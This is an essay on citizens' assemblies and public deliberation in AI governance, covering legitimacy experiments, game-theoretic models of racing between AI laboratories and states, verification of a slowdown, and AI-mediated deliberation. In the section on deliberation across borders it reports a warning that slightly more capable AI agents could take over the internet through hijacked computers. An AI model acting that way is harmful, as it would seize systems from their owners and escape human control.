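*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) looks at what else might help people accept a decision they opposed. It reports an experiment with 181 online participants on questions such as a large rise in the minimum wage. Some had a long spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and views, and some used an interactive display that placed people on a scale from opposition to support and played recordings of their experiences. Every participant was then told that the decision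 had gone against them. Those who had used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate, and they trusted and understood people on the other side more. However, they were not consistently more willing to engage with those people, and some became more aware of the divisions.

The sample was small, and nobody's wages depended on the answer. The result is also slightly worrying, because the display made people more accepting of a decision without giving them more influence over it. An organisation with no intention of changing its decision could use the same tool.

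### From abortion and climate to AI

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that authorities cherry-pick recommendations. A company has the same reasons as a Spanish town council to prefer proposals that are cheap and fit its plans, and its users cannot vote its leaders out. In Spain, support inside the authority made the biggest difference, so a panel on AI will probably achieve most when somebody inside the company already wants what it recommends. Outsiders will also find it harder to measure the panel's influence. A journalist could compare France's climate law with the Convention's report, but only the company can see most of what goes into training a model.

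European panels on technology show that policy can match a panel's advice without the panel having influenced it. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the Belgian panel on AI and a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds. Both panels' recommendations largely agreed with existing EU policy on investing in new technology and working with private firms. They blame how the organisers presented the subject, including demonstrations that resembled a trade show. In their view, the panels built support for policies that large technology companies had already shaped.

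Their account comes from watching the sessions, with no comparison group that heard a different presentation, so they cannot rule out that the members simply agreed with the policy. Either way, the EU could not count the agreement as evidence that it had followed the panels.

The results on public acceptance are less certain to carry over to companies, because the experiments in Ireland and Belgium were about decisions by governments, parliaments or voters. Irish participants knew they could vote against politicians who ignored an assembly, but a company's users have no such remedy and might see a panel the company paid for as publicity. However, panels raised acceptance most among people who distrusted politicians, and they might do the same among people who distrust technology companies. Researchers could test this by repeating the Irish experiment with a company making the final decision.

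Publicity also matters, because a panel can make its result easier for outsiders to accept only if they have heard of it. Two-thirds of Irish voters at the polls in 2018 knew about the country's assembly because it dealt with a subject they would soon vote on. Few people have heard of the panels that AI companies have held.

Abortion was also an unusually stable subject. The medical facts hardly changed in the year between the assembly's vote and the referendum, and the Irish had been arguing about the moral question for decades. AI changes much faster, so Ireland's experience applies best to questions about values in AI governance.

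Some practices from other subjects would be easy to copy in AI governance. After Dakota County in Minnesota turned a citizens' jury's advice into a land use plan, it brought the jurors back to vote on whether the plan reflected their recommendations. OpenAI could have done the same with the people whose answers it turned into amendments to its Model Spec. The nearest equivalent to participatory budgeting would be for a company to set aside a fixed amount of computing power for safety research and let a panel choose between projects. The company would have less room to support only the choices it liked, because it would have committed the resources before the panel chose.

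The "consent assemblies" proposed by Kyi and colleagues would also make influence easier to see. People chosen by lot would decide, on behalf of everyone affected, whether a developer may use a body of personal data to train generative AI, and on what conditions. Nobody has tried this yet. A refusal would be much harder to reinterpret than a list of 149 proposals, but outsiders would need access to the developer's training records to check whether it had complied.

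## Whether deliberation can work across borders and at the pace of AI

A citizens' assembly on abortion or climate reports to a government that can change the law. A frontier AI model built in California can affect people in nearly every country, and no single government can make law for all of them. Time may also be short. According to a column in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI agents only a little more capable than today's could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers within six to 12 months. A full citizens' assembly usually takes most of a year, so one that began on the day of his warning might report too late.

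### A worldwide consultation in three stages

In 2023 Landemore, Sorota and Tang wanted assemblies around the world to lead up to a global one. In August 2026 Landemore argued that there may not be several years to spare for this, though she would still prefer it if there were. Her new plan starts with the quickest method and lets slower ones correct it if time allows.

| Stage | What happens | What it adds |
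|---|---|---|
| 1. Consultation, within months | AI models ask people everywhere what they want from AI and draft a short statement that most could accept | Speed and reach |
| 2. Online deliberation | People from different countries discuss the draft in real time, with AI facilitators | Human arguments that test the draft and replace parts of it |
| 3. Assemblies, over several years | Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed a global assembly | A body that can ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts |

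The first stage depends on the AI companies. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach about a billion people a month, and no government or broadcaster has two-way contact with so many. Landemore therefore thinks the heads of these companies, rather than elected leaders, may be best placed to run the consultation. The second stage has smaller precedents. Tang recalls that at Taiwan's 2024 assembly on online fraud, participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea went any further. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, points to Engaged California, a state platform where residents are discussing how AI affects work.

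Landemore has doubts about her own first stage. Chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, and the models would add their own bias. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or more individualist than those of any society. A model could also turn millions of answers into a draft in a way no one could trace. She suggests reporting results by region, because many people in Europe and North America stress personal privacy, while many in Africa and India care more about development and control over their own data.

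She also replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected these texts instead of throwing them out. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because women won the vote by campaigning in countries whose parliaments could change the rules, and a worldwide draft would come with no parliament to correct it.

The bigger weakness may be that a quick consultation can cover only broad principles. A statement that most of the world would accept will probably be about as general as "AI should be respectful", which Americans readily endorsed when Anthropic consulted them in 2023. The plan leaves harder questions, such as how long to hold back a dangerous model, to its later stages, which may come too late.

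### A trusted witness to a slowdown

Along with his warning, Amodei called on developers on 12 September to slow the rate at which their models improve, and promised independent evaluators the same access to Anthropic's systems that employees have. Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, replied that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because they are racing each other within a larger race between the United States and China. Each company fears its rivals, and the two governments fear each other. Companies and officials use the race between the countries to argue against binding rules on the race between the companies.

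Landemore and Tang compare both races to a "stag hunt", a story they take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. If one leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only after they stop trusting the others to stay.

Suppose two laboratories each choose either to pace, meaning slow down for safety, or to race. The numbers are one laboratory's gains.

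| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 3 |

If both laboratories pace, each gets 4, and neither wants to switch to racing, which would give it 3. If both race, neither wants to switch to pacing, because pacing alone gives 0. Each laboratory's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. A laboratory that puts the chance of its rival pacing at 60% can expect 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 from pacing and a certain 3 from racing, so it races. At 80%, it can expect 3.2 from pacing, so it paces. The two choices are equal at 75%, so two laboratories that would both rather pace will end up racing if each is only 70% sure that the other will pace.

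More players make this harder. If six companies must all hold back, each needs at least a 75% chance that the other five will all do the same. If their choices are independent, each of those five must be about 94% likely to hold back.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the way out is assurance rather than force, and that assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the laboratories invite them and set the risk limits they apply. Landemore and Tang propose as the witness a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both laboratories and governments. If the assembly's testimony raised a laboratory's confidence from 60% to 90%, the expected value of pacing would rise from 2.4 to 3.6, and the laboratory would slow down voluntarily.

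Now suppose that racing while the other laboratory paces is worth 5, because a lead is worth more than a shared slowdown. Racing is then better whether the other paces (5 against 4) or races (3 against 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and perfect assurance does not solve it, because a laboratory that was certain its rival would pace would still race.

Someone would have to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for racing alone would remove the incentive to cheat, and fast detection might too. If the rival noticed and went back to racing, the cheat would get 3 instead of 5, so cheating would average less than the 4 from mutual restraint once the chance of detection passed 50%. That requires inspectors who can see the cheating and a rival ready to respond, and an assembly cannot supply either.

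### Which game AI developers are playing

The payoffs of racing or pausing depend on how much a lead is worth and how bad it would be for everyone to race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure. The formula leaves out disasters that hit both sides, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and losing control of AI is a later one, so anyone who thinks such a disaster is close will reject it.

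Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a similar dilemma but change the payoffs. They argue that racing leaves less time for safety research and for laws, which makes it worse for both sides to race. They also doubt that a lead would last, because a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. A government with any doubt that its rival would hold back would still race, since both choices give it 3 if the rival holds back, but racing gives it 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Their argument therefore also depends on their further claim that a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to race.

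*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The system would also have to improve so fast that its makers might well lose control of it. The paper concludes that the assumption used to justify a race also makes racing disastrous, and that states face a trust problem they can solve.

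*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a rough idea of how likely disaster must be before both sides in an AI race are better off choosing safety. Two players who always choose safety get 59 each over the whole game. Two who never do get 68 each unless a disaster wipes out their winnings, so on average they get 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding one. Safety is therefore better for both once the risk of disaster passes about 13%. Even then, the unsafe choice earns a player more in each round, whatever the other player does.

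Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The two models differ too much for a direct comparison, but a few percentage points of disagreement about the risk could clearly decide whether a government sees any reason to stop. Roussel and colleagues find that a race between two states can take four forms:

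- **Safe Harmony:** both states fear catastrophe so much that each would pause whatever the other did.
- **Trust:** both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat. This is the stag hunt.
- **Subversion:** the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. This is most likely when the two are nearly level.

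Assurance by itself helps only in the second case. The more a state expects the winner to gain, the less room there is for a joint pause. Roussel and colleagues judge that this room is currently limited but growing as more people worry about losing control of AI.

Leaders' public statements suggest that the governments are not yet in a stag hunt. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Trump said when he rejected a slowdown, and The New Indian Express quotes his treasury secretary as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), written for the campaign group Eumans, reports that China's foreign ministry answered Amodei with a warning against fearmongering and "vicious competition". Amodei holds that democratic countries can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. Either government may be more worried in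 private, but for now the version in which racing alone has a payoff of 5 seems to fit them better.

It is harder to tell whether AI laboratories would slow down together. Their leaders say they want to, and Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI recently paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security. But she also describes a 2025 clause in OpenAI's safety framework that lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A company can also lose customers and researchers with every week of delay. The US government could bind all American companies at once, and a law with penalties would change their incentives more reliably than an assembly's recommendation.

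A witness must also be able to observe what is happening. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a US government-commissioned assessment of AI risk, told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm a Chinese slowdown does not yet exist. The column in The New Indian Express makes the same point through the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests. That treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them reliably, and a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions. Access from the inside would help, but it may not be enough. Miranda Bogen, who runs a research programme on AI governance, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other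 tools.

An assembly could still help decide what evaluators should look for and how much risk is too much, so that the companies no longer set the limits they are judged against. It might also make leaders take the danger more seriously, though public opinion has not done so yet. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but the US government still rejected a slowdown.

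### Global assemblies so far

The 2021 pilot that Landemore and colleagues cited dealt with climate change. Its organisers picked 100 places around the world by lottery, favouring densely populated ones, and recruited candidates there through local groups. The 100 members chosen met online, with interpreters, and sent a declaration to that year's UN climate summit, where negotiators had no duty to answer it. The pilot showed that people with no common language can deliberate together, but it left open whether anyone would act on what they said.

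A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly followed in September 2024, backed by Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. It began with climate, and Patel and Wilson, who were helping to set it up, planned to start work on AI in early 2026. The assembly's planning paper named "institutional docking", or attaching the assembly to a body that can use its advice, as the first step.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked on Anthropic's public constitution, runs a lighter exercise called Global Dialogues. It regularly asks about a thousand people in some 70 countries for their views on AI and lets them vote on one another's answers. This is fast enough to follow changes in the technology, but participants get no expert briefings and don't discuss the issues at length, so it is more like a good poll than a citizens' assembly.

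Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about 30 supporting organisations, wants to bring citizen deliberation on AI into the United Nations. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, which helped to organise the protest letter before the Bletchley summit. The campaign published a white paper in Geneva in July 2026, to coincide with the UN's Global Dialogue, and later that month sent recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for assemblies that communities can run themselves. The campaign is asking for a place in an existing process, which is more realistic than asking for a new one. But the Dialogue cannot bind states or companies, so even a formal place in it would let citizens be heard without giving them any power.

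The European Union's citizens' panels are the best evidence that deliberation can work across borders, and *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a practitioner's essay, uses them to argue that it can. But the EU has a Commission that convenes the panels, as well as interpreters, courts and a parliament that its citizens elect together. At the global level, there are interpreters but no equivalent of the other institutions.

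### Letting AI carry part of the discussion

Facilitators and interpreters are expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" (2024), named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps a small group write a joint statement. Each person writes an opinion, and a model drafts several possible statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system puts forward the one with the widest predicted support. Members criticise it and the system revises it. In tests with several thousand people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. That is a modest lead, and people can agree with a well-written statement without settling their conflict.

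Deliberation still requires every participant to be present. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a November 2026 paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested whether an AI agent can interview a person and then argue for her in a discussion with other agents. Through such agents, people could take part in far more discussions than they have time for. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a similar system from Singapore, Habermolt, whose users can read what their agents said and correct them.

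Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 discussions on how to govern swarms of AI agents, in which agents acted on behalf of simulated people. The agents agreed at the earliest possible moment every time, because everyone was satisfied with a general statement. They began to disagree when the researchers then made them divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

In 5,947 such discussions, agents brought the final budget closer to their clients' wishes when the clients had told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. Speaking later also helped, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than those built on four other models. Instructions to argue more analytically made no difference. Sanders's complaint about unequal speakers therefore applies to agents too, but here the advantage went to people who knew how to instruct an agent or happened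 to have a more influential one.

The third experiment involved 746 real people. Each took part in three processes: a discussion with four AI agents, a discussion in which an agent spoke for them, and an interview with a single AI that then wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, and they preferred having an agent speak for them to the single AI. Discussion through an agent scored 68% of the way from the single AI to direct discussion on satisfaction, and 82% of the way on fairness.

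These results are good for a substitute, but even in the direct discussion all the other speakers were machines, so the experiment cannot show how agents compare with a conversation among people. Participants also changed their views less when an agent spoke for them, which matters if the purpose of deliberation is for people to learn.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also discuss information that companies and governments cannot share with the public. This might help with emergency reviews, where jurors may need to see dangerous details. But a citizen whose agent had read secret test results could not check whether it had represented her well, so she would have to trust it with what Lafont calls blind deference.

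### Seats, states and software

An assembly can sample humanity, but it cannot create the worldwide public that Buchanan and Keohane found missing. An assembly of 100 that mirrored the world's population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans, and probably no Peruvians. This treats people equally, but Washington would hardly accept such an assembly as the judge of whether American companies were keeping their commitments. If Americans and Chinese got equal blocks of seats, both governments might trust it more, but it could no longer claim to represent humanity. A larger assembly would include more countries but would not solve this problem. Tang has argued, in a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, that groups of 1,000 and 10,000 people tend to agree on the same things, but that even 10,000 leaves out almost everyone, so local meetings would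 have to feed into the assembly.

No one would be obliged to respond to Landemore's global text. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. However, governments adopted that declaration themselves, through the UN General Assembly. She hopes that states refusing to join would lose access to joint safety research and computer chips, but the United States, which has the most control over advanced chips, is also among the countries most likely to refuse.

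One remedy is to attach the assembly to an institution that already has power. According to an article from Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas once proposed putting a global citizens' assembly on OpenAI's board, either alongside the appointed directors or in their place. That would reach only one company, and only with its consent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the emphasis on temporary panels and would pay more attention to lasting groups of citizens who can act together. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown. Because the companies need them, these employees may have more leverage than 1,000 people chosen by lot.

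States that suppress dissent are a harder problem for the witness than for the consultation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI are not officially available in mainland China, so the first stage of Landemore's plan would miss about a sixth of humanity unless Chinese companies joined in. The organisers of a consultation can acknowledge that gap, but a witness to a slowdown between the United States and China would need Chinese members who were free to report cheating by their own government. Washington would not believe members chosen by Beijing. If organisers recruited them secretly, Beijing would not recognise the result and the members would be in danger.

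In the first stage of Landemore's plan, models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would summarise what people around the world think of those same companies. The companies' control of the models would matter even if nobody manipulated the results. Canada's machine-written summary softened disagreement even though officials checked it, and in the DeepMind experiment the choice of model changed who had influence. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft and recording their disagreements, but she concedes that a few laboratories would still control the models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees promise in AI tools that open deliberation to far more people, but warns that public institutions lack the capacity to govern them.

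Organisers could fix some of these problems by publishing every answer, as Canada did, running the same answers through models from rival companies and countries, and having people check a random sample by hand. An independent body would need to hold the data and pay for the computing, so that the companies supplied only software and had no say over the result.
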